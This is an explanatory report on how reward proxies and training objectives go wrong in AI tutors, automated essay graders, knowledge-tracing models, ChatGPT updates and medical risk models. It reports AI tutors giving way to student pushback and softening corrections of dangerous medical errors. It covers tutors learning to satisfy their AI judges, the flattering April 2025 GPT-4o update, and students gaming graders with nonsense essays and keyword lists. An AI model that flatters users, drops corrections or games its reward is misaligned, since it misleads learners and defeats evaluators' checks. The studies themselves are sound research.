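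The largest of the new tutors gave away answers in 9% of conversations, the same as before training, but its teaching changed in other ways. In a separate set of simulated lessons, requests for the student to justify an answer rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of its teaching moves, and explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9%. It also stopped asking students to work independently. A human teacher withdraws help gradually because the benefit comes over many problems, but each training conversation covered only one. Encouragement stayed at about 2% of moves because the reward did not count it, whereas the engagement-rewarded tutor in the previous section used it for a quarter of its turns.

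### Simulated students and AI judges

No real students took part in training either of these mathematics tutors. A simulated student costs little to run and can be taught any number of times, but it may respond to teaching quite differently from a person. Its gains may also be a poor measure of teaching quality. In tests by Macina and colleagues, two tutors that gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of conversations still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14, while the competent tutors all produced gains between 0.19 and 0.29. Much of the gain seems to have come from the student's own attempts.

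*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of simulated student as sources of reward for a chess tutor: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, prompted to act as a student, and a small model trained on the records of real players. GPT-5.4 imitated players poorly. Given a player's history, it predicted that player's next move in 23% of positions, compared with 51% for simulators trained for individual players.

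To train the tutor, Yang and colleagues showed it a chess position and a real player's bad move, and it wrote advice. The simulated student read the advice and chose a new move. The more the move improved, according to a chess engine, the more reward the tutor earned. Competitive players then rated advice from three tutors without knowing which tutor had written it.

| Source of the reward | Replies without a misleading error | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Fit to the student (1–5) |
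|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Prompted GPT-5.4 | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The tutor with the GPT-5.4 student made misleading errors slightly more often than the tutor with no reinforcement learning, plausibly because a capable model can find a better move even when the advice is wrong, so the tutor is rewarded for bad advice. However, each tutor received 74 ratings, so the drop from 75.7% to 71.6% amounts to three ratings.

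StudentSim's lead over the tutor without reinforcement learning is larger, at 11 ratings, but the comparison was uneven because the StudentSim reward also included a penalty for misdescribing the board and a check on teaching style, which the GPT-5.4 reward lacked. The penalty could account for much of the gain in accuracy, and the style check for much of the better fit. Yang and colleagues reply that both checks require access to the trained simulator's internal workings, which outsiders don't have for GPT-5.4. That is a practical advantage of their method, but it doesn't show that the simulated student itself caused the gains.

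Another problem is that Yang and colleagues count readiness to follow advice as a strength in a simulator. After reading advice, their simulated chess players switched to the engine's preferred move 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4. This doesn't show whether the real players would have followed the advice, because a language model wrote the advice in the chess data and the target was always the engine's move. A tutor that trains with such willing students may never learn how to respond to a student who doesn't understand.

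AI judges also apply different standards for what counts as a leak. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B leaked in 29% of conversations before any training. Macina and colleagues tested the same untrained model on problems from the same collection and got 93%. The prompts and the judges differed. For example, Macina and colleagues instructed their training judge to count it as a leak if the tutor names the key method before the student has tried anything. When they retested the tutor that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had trained, it leaked in 83% of conversations. The 5.4% in the earlier table is therefore hard to interpret without reference to the judge that produced it.

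A tutor can also learn to satisfy its judge without teaching well. Both teams therefore used one model as the judge in training and another in the final tests. This should expose tricks that work on only one judge, but not mistakes that the two judges share.

### Giving way to the student

He and colleagues also saw their medical tutor agree with mistakes during training. Some of their early rewards favoured friendliness or a pleasant tone. The tutor became too agreeable and sometimes softened or skipped a correction when a student drew a dangerous medical conclusion. The researchers call this "sycophantic safety avoidance", after sycophancy, the usual term for a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A friendliness reward encourages this because people rarely enjoy being told they are wrong.

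The redesigned reward adds up marks for the structure of the tutor's output, its analysis of each student and of the group, and its medical accuracy and safety. If the mark for accuracy, safety or required format is negative, a veto sets the total to −15, so high marks elsewhere cannot make up for leaving a dangerous error uncorrected.

Early in training with this reward, the veto applied to 8–12% of the tutor's attempts. The rate later settled below 2%, and He and colleagues conclude that the tutor had learned the limits. The fall is encouraging, but some of it may reflect tidier formatting, because malformed output also triggers the veto. It also doesn't show whether the new reward works better than the old ones, because it happened entirely under the new reward.

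Better evidence comes from a version trained without the veto. On one set of cases, it scored 6.92 out of 10 for medical professionalism and safety, compared with 8.26 for the full version. Its score for teaching strategy was almost unchanged, at 8.30 compared with 8.33, so the teaching score alone would not have revealed the problem.

Ready-made language models also give in when students push back. Enkelejda Kasneci and Gjergji Kasneci of the Technical University of Munich (TUM) built a test around 360 traps in mathematics, computer science, economics and three natural sciences. Each trap contains a misconception, the correct explanation and a plausible way to make the misconception sound right. The student states the misconception, the tutor responds, and the student then objects, for example by using advanced terminology, citing a teacher or class notes, or asking the tutor not to make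 them feel wrong. The test measures whether the tutor keeps to the correction in its last reply.

*Why AI Tutors Need Corrective Courage* (TUM, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as tutors, gave way to pressure in about 14% of 4,529 replies. GPT-5.2 was more vulnerable to appeals to authority and emotion, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a change of context. The models sometimes backed down even when they had reasoned correctly about the subject, so lack of knowledge does not explain every failure. The two researchers treat the 14% as a warning sign to investigate before schools use such tutors. Every conversation in the test applied pressure, so the figure does not show how often real students get a false belief confirmed.

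*SafeTutors* covers a wider range of harms. Hazra and colleagues defined 11 categories with 48 more specific risks, including dependence on the tutor, weak self-checking and false explanations. They wrote 3,135 single questions and 2,820 longer conversations in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and tested 11 models on them. Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether each response was harmful.

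Every model did badly in several categories. The rate of "pedagogical" harm rose from 17.7% for single questions to 77.8% in longer conversations. This category covers too much trust in the AI's authority, dependence on it and emotional attachment to it, not leaked answers or bad explanations. The highest rate of answer leakage for single questions was 37.9%, from Qwen2.5-72B in chemistry.

Hazra and colleagues designed the longer conversations, usually five to eight turns, so that the student steers the tutor step by step towards a particular harm. The single questions were different items, so the comparison mixes the effect of length with the effect of pressure and doesn't show that tutors simply get worse as a conversation goes on. Harm from false or misleading information fell from 60.5% to 11.9% in the longer conversations. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the extra context helped the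 models get their facts right, but the change of items could also explain part of the fall. The averages across all 11 categories rose by only 6 points in physics and chemistry and 11 in mathematics.

### Is training on human approval to blame?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback may cause both faults, since people who rate replies may well prefer full solutions and dislike contradiction, but none of these studies tests this directly. Macina and colleagues rely on previous work to argue that rating replies one at a time puts a tutor that withholds answers at a disadvantage. Their own experiments compare rewards for teaching and do not vary the earlier training on human preferences.

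The TUM test and *SafeTutors* examine finished models, so they show how the models behave under pressure but can't identify which part of training makes them agree with mistakes. He and colleagues come closest, because they saw excessive agreement develop under a reward for friendliness. However, they do not say that this reward came from people's ratings, and they give no figures for the effect.

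Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model, one with human approval ratings and one without, and then having students object to correct explanations from both. Outside education, the best-known case is an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

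## How do automated graders and models of student knowledge go wrong?

Tutoring software often relies on other programs to mark students' writing and estimate what they know. These programs learn from past data and can be accurate on average while making mistakes that any teacher would call absurd. Students can exploit some of these mistakes to get marks they don't deserve. Other mistakes affect students who are working honestly and don't know anything is wrong.

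### How an essay grader learns

A traditional essay grader learns to reproduce marks that people have given. One well-documented example is e-rater, which belongs to the American testing organisation ETS. As Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, explain, the program first turns each essay into about a dozen numbers called features. These cover things like grammar errors, sentence variety, word length and the rarity of the vocabulary. It then predicts the score with a weighted sum:

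$$\hat{s} = b_0 + b_1 f_1 + b_2 f_2 + \dots + b_k f_k$$

Here $f_1$ to $f_k$ are the features. Training sets the weights $b_0$ to $b_k$ so that the predicted score $\hat{s}$ is as close as possible to the human scores on a large set of essays.

The objective is therefore agreement with human graders, and the features are proxies for what those graders look for. A feature can get a large weight if it correlates with good marks, whatever the reason. Length is the obvious example, because people who write well under time pressure also tend to write more. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found a correlation of 0.71 between human scores and word counts in ASAP 2.0, a collection of student essays. Squaring this gives about 0.5, so a grader that only counted words could account for half of the variation in marks.

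Such a grader works tolerably well until someone writes a poor essay using the words that earn high scores. In a 2001 study that Cahill and colleagues describe, experts tried to write essays that e-rater would score wrongly. They found it easier to get a score that was too high than one that was too low, and at the time, repeating the same paragraphs was enough to inflate the score.

### Nonsense essays and keyword lists

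In 2014, Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three undergraduates built the BABEL Generator, a program that takes a few keywords and produces a grammatical but meaningless essay. They based its design largely on published descriptions of e-rater's features. One BABEL essay on snow and holidays contains the question, "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?"

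Education Week (2014) reported that a BABEL essay scored 5.4 out of 6, which placed it in the 90th percentile. The score came from MY Access!, a writing-practice program. According to Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper*, the program used the same scoring technology as the second reader of essays for the Graduate Management Admission Test.

Cahill and colleagues then tested e-rater itself on 106,239 BABEL essays, written for 100 questions from real exams. The 2014 version gave most of them a 4 or a 5, and none set off its built-in warnings for problems such as repetition. A 2016 version with a new measure of coherence lowered many scores to 3, which was still far too high.

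The BABEL essays used such rare words that their vocabulary scores did not overlap at all with those of real essays. A human grader would find this suspicious. But a weighted sum only combines the feature values, with no check on whether any student writes like that, so the rare words, correct spelling and varied sentences added up to a good mark.

ETS researchers responded by training a separate program to detect BABEL essays, and it classified all 41,260 test essays correctly. By their breakdown, it also flagged 90 of 434,656 essays from real exams. Human graders had given 89 of these the lowest score or judged them impossible to score.

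Perelman replied in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that the detector "solves a problem that does not exist", because no student could use BABEL during an exam. He had meant to show that students could memorise the proxies that the grader rewards, such as long and rare words, and put them into any essay. His objection seems fair, and Cahill and colleagues concede that partial nonsense would be harder to detect.

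However, mild gaming may not raise scores much. Cahill and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in exam essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80–90% of the e-rater scores did not change. ETS also sends essays from high-stakes exams to further human graders when e-rater and the first human grader disagree widely. BABEL showed that e-rater did not measure meaning, but it did not show that many students were getting undeserved marks.

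In 2020, American pupils tricked the automated grader on Edgenuity, a platform for online classes. The Independent reported the case of a boy who got 50 out of 100 for his first short-answer homework. His mother worked out by trial and error that the program was looking for keywords. He then wrote two full sentences followed by a list of possibly relevant words, and got full marks on every assignment.

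According to the platform's explanation, quoted in a comment on Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* (2020), an answer to some questions got 0% if it contained no keywords and 100% if it contained at least one. For other questions, the percentage depended on the number of keywords. Techdirt reports that the boy's list for a question about the advantages of Constantinople's location included "wealth", "caravan" and "India".

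Edgenuity's grader looks like a fixed rule that a person wrote, so it is probably not an example of faulty learning, although the press called it AI. Still, the proxy was just as poor. More than 20,000 American schools used the platform, according to Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system*, but short answers were only a small part of the work. Curmudgucation (2020), an education blog, quotes the company's reply that its algorithms should not "supplant" teachers' grading.

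Comparing an automated grader with human graders on honest work can't reveal this kind of weakness, because honest work contains no BABEL essays and few bare lists of keywords. To find it, developers have to try to fool the grader. The same is true of the AI judges that researchers use to train tutors, except that there a learning algorithm exploits the weakness.

### Whether language models still reward padding and style

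Newer graders often use large language models, and at least one of them is much harder to fool with padding. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) tested a grader for short answers about situations such as a quarrel between two students leading a project. A model from OpenAI's GPT-5 family identifies relevant behaviours in each answer, such as suggesting a way to resolve the conflict, and a regression turns them into a score from 1 to 5. The researchers altered 545 real answers in several ways and had the grader rescore them.

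| Change to the answers | Mean length in words | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 107.4 | 2.82 |
| Description of the scenario added | 95.7 | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence about being respectful added | 66.0 | 3.28 |
| Answer moved to another question on the same skill | 54.0 | 2.38 |
| Answer moved to a question on a different skill | 54.0 | 1.69 |

Repeating the answer lowered the score. In an earlier grader that another team tested, the same trick had raised scores by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6. A memorised sentence helped slightly. Answers moved to another question on the same skill kept about 65% of their marks above the minimum of 1, so a student who memorised one good answer about teamwork could still do fairly well on an unrelated teamwork question. Walsh and Ivan conclude that the grader penalises off-topic answers appropriately,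 which seems too generous given this result. Both work for the company that runs the test, and they examined only their own grader.

*Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025) describes a research competition in which the organisers gave language models questions with shuffled words, random text or material from the wrong source, and had other models rate the answers. The organisers' own baseline evaluator lowered its average rating only from 65 to 49. Some answers may have deserved good ratings because the model recognised that the question was impossible, but the organisers doubt that this explains such a small drop.

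Automated graders can also mark students down for style. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the style of 180 student responses without changing the correctness of the content. Grammar errors, informal language and non-native phrasing all lowered essay marks, by between 0.64 and 4.25 standard deviations, but made little difference in mathematics and programming. A teacher may have good reason to deduct marks for grammar in an essay, but here the prompt had explicitly told the models not to be biased by style.

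A small test from Estonia raises the possibility that models overrate text written by models. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 20 school-leaving essays, and an automated grader gave 19 of them the maximum of 27 points. The same grader gave real pupils' essays an average of 18.2, while human graders gave them an average of 13.95. The generated essays may have been excellent, and marks from human graders who did not know who wrote each essay would help to settle this.

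### A grader that is wrong about honest work

Mo Zhang and Matt Johnson of ETS tested GPT-4o as an essay grader without trying to fool it. FutureEd's *New Evidence Affirms Teachers Should Go Slow Using AI to Grade Essays* describes their study, which was unpublished at the time. The researchers used 13,121 argumentative essays that American students in grades 8 to 12 had written between 2015 and 2019. Trained graders had already scored the essays from 1 to 6. GPT-4o scored them again with the same marking guide, but without example essays or information about the students' race or ethnicity.

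GPT-4o gave an average score of 2.8, compared with 3.7 from the human graders, and awarded three 6s, compared with their 732. The gap was larger for Asian American students, who averaged 4.3 from the human graders and 3.2 from GPT-4o. That is a difference of 1.1 points, compared with about 0.9 for white, Black and Hispanic students. Adding 0.9 to every GPT-4o score would correct most of the overall gap, but it would not remove the extra penalty for Asian American students.

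Zhang and Johnson don't know the cause. FutureEd's article suggests that the shortage of 6s may have hurt Asian American students most, since they wrote the strongest essays on average. If so, the model may score excellent essays too low, whoever writes them. Researchers could check this by comparing students from different groups whose essays received the same human score.

Automated graders can also favour particular groups. According to the same article, a 2012 study found that e-rater gave inflated scores to students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong on an English test. Some of them may have memorised well-structured paragraphs that human graders recognised as off-topic. If so, the inflation came partly from students exploiting the grader, whereas the students GPT-4o penalised had done nothing unusual.

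This difference affects how developers can find the problem. Comparing GPT-4o's marks with human marks on honest essays, group by group, was enough to expose its harshness, but the same comparison would not have revealed that e-rater gave high scores to BABEL's nonsense essays.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures may not apply to its successors, but *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* also found that the models' main fault was marking too strictly, not favouring long essays. Ordinary malfunctions can also produce wrong marks, as in the 2025 scoring error in Massachusetts.

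### Right answers for wrong reasons

A grader can also have high overall accuracy yet fail on the cases that matter most. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) studied 20,964 responses from Eedi, an online mathematics platform. In each response, a student answered one of 15 multiple-choice questions and wrote a short explanation. Expert raters found a right answer with faulty reasoning in 343 responses (1.6%).

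A program that checks only the answer can confirm a student's mistaken rule. For example, a student working out (−8) − (−5) may write that 8 minus 5 is 3, and that the answer is −3 because there are negatives. The answer is correct, but the same rule gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), which equals 3.

In a follow-up paper, *The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) trained a small language model called BERT to find misconceptions and tested it on 3,702 new responses. The model identified every wrong answer and correctly passed 99.3% of the students who had reasoned soundly. But it flagged only 57% of the 61 students who had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

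These figures imply an overall accuracy of about 98.9%. A program that ignored the explanations and classed the reasoning behind every right answer as good would score 98.4%, but it would catch none of the 61.

BERT seems to have learned something close to this rule. The researchers estimated how much each part of the input contributed to the model's verdicts. The answer counted for more than the explanation when BERT missed faulty reasoning behind a right answer, and for less when BERT caught it. Relying on the answer is a shortcut, because in the training data the answer usually predicts the quality of the reasoning. Several standard remedies, such as giving the rare cases more weight in training, brought no clear improvement.

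Larger models did better, even though they were not trained on these data. In the first paper, Google's Gemini 3 Flash caught 84% of the 61 cases, against 57% for a small trained model. With so few cases, Gemini's true rate could be anywhere from 72% to 91%. It recognised sound reasoning 94% of the time. The paper estimates 4.3 false alarms for each genuine detection, apparently by applying the 6% error rate to students with wrong answers as well. If only flagged students who reasoned soundly count as false alarms, the figure is at most about 2.7.

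The follow-up study tested Gemma 4, an open model that runs on an ordinary computer. It also caught 84%, but it wrongly flagged 18% of the students with sound reasoning, or about eight false alarms per detection. Imran and Bulathwela therefore propose a separate category for explanations too brief to judge, and a follow-up question before the software alerts a teacher. A false alarm would then do little harm, since explaining one's reasoning is useful practice. They have not yet tested these questions with students.

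Better questions may be a simpler remedy. Two of the 15 questions accounted for 71% of the cases, because a common wrong method happened to give the right answer with their numbers. The fraction warm-up that Pelánek and Effenberger describe had the same flaw. If the question had been (−5) − (−8), the mistaken rule would have given a wrong answer.

### Estimates that move the wrong way

Student models can be wrong in a stranger way. In Bayesian knowledge tracing, a right answer is always evidence that the student has the skill. *Deep knowledge tracing* replaces this explicit inference with a neural network trained on many students' answers. After each answer, the network estimates the probability that the student would correctly answer a question on each skill in the course.

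Yeung and Yeung (2018), in *Addressing Two Problems in Deep Knowledge Tracing via Prediction-Consistent Regularization*, found that a model's estimate of a student's skill sometimes fell after the student answered a question on that skill correctly, and sometimes rose after a wrong answer. In a hypothetical case, an estimate of 0.60 for ordering decimals might fall after the student orders a set of decimals correctly.

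| Question and result | New estimate, decimals | New estimate, fractions | Next question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decimals, right | 0.52 | 0.80 | Fractions |
| 2. Fractions, right | 0.75 | 0.78 | Decimals |
| 3. Decimals, right | 0.68 | 0.85 | Fractions |

The student has made no mistakes, but the estimate of their knowledge of decimals falls after both right answers on decimals. If a tutor set exercises until that estimate was high enough, each of these right answers would leave the student further from finishing.

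Training allows it because the objective checks only the prediction for the next question. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is the average of

$$\ell_t = -\ln P_t(\text{the student's actual answer to question } t+1)$$

where $P_t$ is the network's estimate after answer $t$. If the student also gets the fourth question right, the loss for this sequence depends on 0.80, 0.75 and 0.85. The 0.52 and the 0.68 never enter the calculation, and changing either of them to 0.01 would leave the loss exactly the same. In real data, students sometimes get two decimals questions in a row, which does put some pressure on these estimates. But where two skills often alternate, the network can predict the next answer well and still produce nonsense about the skill the student has just practised.

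In Yeung and Yeung's real example, the estimate of a student's skill with decimals rose after the student ordered decimals incorrectly, then fell after the student got a fractions question wrong. The researchers checked the records and found that failure on either skill predicted failure on the other about equally well. After a wrong decimals answer, students got the next fractions question wrong in 367 of 448 cases (82%). After a wrong fractions answer, they got the next decimals question wrong in 361 of 451 cases (80%). The changes in the estimate therefore can't be defended on the grounds that decimals are a prerequisite for fractions and that failure on fractions is the more telling sign.

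The remedy was to add three penalties to the loss:

$$\text{new loss} = \text{old loss} + a\,r + b\,w_1 + c\,w_2^2$$

The first, $r$, compares the network's new estimate with the answer the student has just given. In the made-up sequence, the estimate of 0.52 would add −ln 0.52 = 0.65 to $r$, while an estimate of 0.80 would add 0.22. The other two penalise large changes in the estimates from one step to the next, across all skills. $a$, $b$ and $c$ set the strength of each penalty.

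Yeung and Yeung compared the two versions on four sets of student records and one simulated set. They measured accuracy as the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Readers can also infer from their measure of direction how often the estimate for the practised skill moved the wrong way.

| Data | Accuracy on the next answer, before → after | Updates in the wrong direction, before → after |
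|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009 | 0.821 → 0.823 | 35% → 28% |
| ASSISTments 2015 | 0.737 → 0.737 | 19% → 9% |
| ASSISTments Challenge | 0.734 → 0.729 | 44% → 35% |
| Engineering statics course | 0.816 → 0.835 | 63% → 26% |
| Simulated students | 0.826 → 0.826 | 58% → 5% |

The original model for the statics course moved the estimate in the wrong direction more than half the time, yet it predicted the next answer about as well as the model for ASSISTments 2009. Measuring accuracy on the next answer was therefore almost no help in detecting the problem.

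The penalties target these contradictions directly, so the reduction is unsurprising. It is more informative that accuracy barely fell. Over a quarter of updates still went the wrong way in three of the five datasets. The penalties on change are also proxies. A model could satisfy them by never changing its estimates, yet some students do grasp an idea suddenly. Yeung and Yeung acknowledge that they don't know how smooth a good model's estimates should be.

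*Survey of Loss Augmented Knowledge Tracing* (2025) reviews the many such additions that researchers have since developed. Language models have not solved the problem. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025) compared deep knowledge tracing with Llama 3-8B, a small open model from Meta, on ASSISTments data from 2009–2010. Even after training on these data, Llama predicted answers less accurately, and its estimates of mastery were less stable and less coherent. Larger models might do better, but the test suggests that a model can write fluently about a student's progress even if it cannot track that progress reliably.

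## What has happened in other applied settings?

Outside education, the best-documented cases are those where someone, often the company that built the system, had access to the training data or the rewards. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually complete account of one such case, a chatbot that kept mentioning goblins.

### A reward for nerdiness

In November 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. The company checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for those words to be included. The company found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The rise did not seem alarming at the time. OpenAI doesn't say how common the words were before.

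A few months later, users and staff noticed a bigger increase in mentions of the creatures with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, which instructed the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT.

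The playful instructions explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was making it worse. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers with and without creature words that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning. The reward for the Nerdy personality, which was meant to be a playful mentor, stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, that reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher.

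The 76.2% figure measures how often the reward favoured these answers, not by how much. The answers that mentioned goblins may have been more playful in other ways, so the audit can't show that the word itself earned the higher reward. But the model would have learned to use the word more either way.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as mentions rose during training with the instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. For example, using invented numbers, if the rate with the instructions tripled from 3% to 9%, the rate without them might have risen from 0.04% to 0.12%. The same network writes replies in every setting, so training that rewards a habit in one setting can make it appear in others.

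The habit could also pass from one model to the next. OpenAI reuses some of its models' answers in *supervised fine-tuning*, a stage of training in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. If the samples mention goblins, the new model learns to mention them too, and its answers may later become samples. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

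OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 fell. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy option. Employees who tried it in Codex noticed the habit immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the prompt twice instructed the model not to mention these or any other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

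GPT-5.5's behaviour is good evidence that the habit had spread beyond the Nerdy setting. OpenAI doesn't report training a model without the reward, or without the reused answers, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

OpenAI points out that a single "little goblin" in an answer is harmless and may even be charming. The goblins became absurd only through repetition, so someone had to count them to see the fault, whereas anyone watching the robot arm flip its brick could see the fault in one attempt.

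### A reward for being liked

A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it made the model flatter people. VentureBeat (2025) reported widespread complaints that the model praised almost any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an April 2025 update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The company trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This is a reasonable proxy, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, among other things.

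OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.3 points above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering reply 0.2 points higher. The honest reply still comes out 0.1 points ahead if either new signal is added alone, but the flattering reply comes out 0.1 points ahead if both are added. Testing the changes one at a time would therefore not reveal the problem.

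The combined update also did well on OpenAI's prepared sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable figures than to these impressions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

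The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked. It relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the update had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings. Users would probably have liked the new version whether or not its answers were better for them.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, users' reactions and the company's monitoring had made the problem clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good.

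OpenAI's account is candid, but it includes no measurements of the flattery and no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. It supports the suspicion that training on human approval makes models too agreeable, though it doesn't show how much of the change that feedback caused.

### The asthma rule

Two well-known medical cases are older and involve simpler programs, which learned to predict an outcome from patients' records. In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several such programs to estimate the chance that a patient with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate program was a neural network. On one set of records, it had a 0.86 probability of rating a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler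 method based on a weighted sum.

The researchers decided not to use the network on patients because another program, which learned readable if-then rules from the same kind of data, had learned that asthma *lowers* the risk of dying from pneumonia (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*). Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team asked the project's doctors about this rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but they thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. This worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

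The programs had therefore learned

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, usual care})$$

while the decision about admission depended on

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, treated at home})$$

Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die despite intensive care, 11% of other patients die, and 25% of the asthmatics would die if sent home. A program that correctly predicts the 5% death rate will rank asthmatics among the safest patients to send home. Testing it on more records wouldn't expose the problem, because the asthmatics in those records also went to intensive care.

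Nobody could read the network's rules, but the simpler program had learned the asthma pattern, so the researchers inferred that the network had too. They knew ways to correct for asthma but were more worried about similar patterns they hadn't found, such as one for pregnant women, who might also have received especially aggressive treatment. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see and change the weight it gave to asthma.

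Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and used a model that is both accurate and readable:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability of death and $\beta_0$ sets the average risk. Each $f_j$ is a curve showing how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. The $f_{ij}$ do the same for a few pairs of features. Because the model only adds these terms together, a doctor can inspect each one and delete or redraw it without changing the rest. The model ranked patients slightly better than logistic regression (0.858 compared with 0.843). It found the asthma pattern again and two others that the 1990s project had missed, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk. The researchers suspected that these patients,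 too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

Editing the model requires medical judgement, because the records can't show what would have happened to asthmatics who stayed at home. Deleting the asthma term stops asthma from lowering a patient's predicted risk but doesn't make it raise that risk. Caruana also warns that removing asthma from the data before training doesn't help, presumably because the program could pick up the same pattern from related features such as wheezing. He notes that the rule isn't wrong for every purpose. An insurer that wants to predict deaths under usual care should keep it.

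### Cost as a stand-in for illness

The asthma rule harmed nobody, because the team found it before using the network. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a program that was already in use across the United States. It helped health systems choose patients for extra support, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type assessed about 200 million people a year.

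The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Cost was a convenient proxy for need because sicker people generally need more care and insurers already record every bill. Most of the industry used it.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, costs averaged \$35,541 for Black patients and \$34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker at the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically selected patients for extra help, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

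The reason is that Black patients' care cost an average of \$1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but some may have had trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work. Discrimination and mistrust of doctors may also have reduced the care Black patients received. The program did not use race as an input, but an accurate forecast of spending still reproduces any inequalities that affect spending.

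The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Most people quote this figure, but it probably overstates what a better program could achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual health during the year, which no program can predict perfectly.

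In a second experiment, which gives a more realistic estimate, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new programs on the same records with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The change made the program worse at finding expensive patients, with the highest-risk group accounting for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%.

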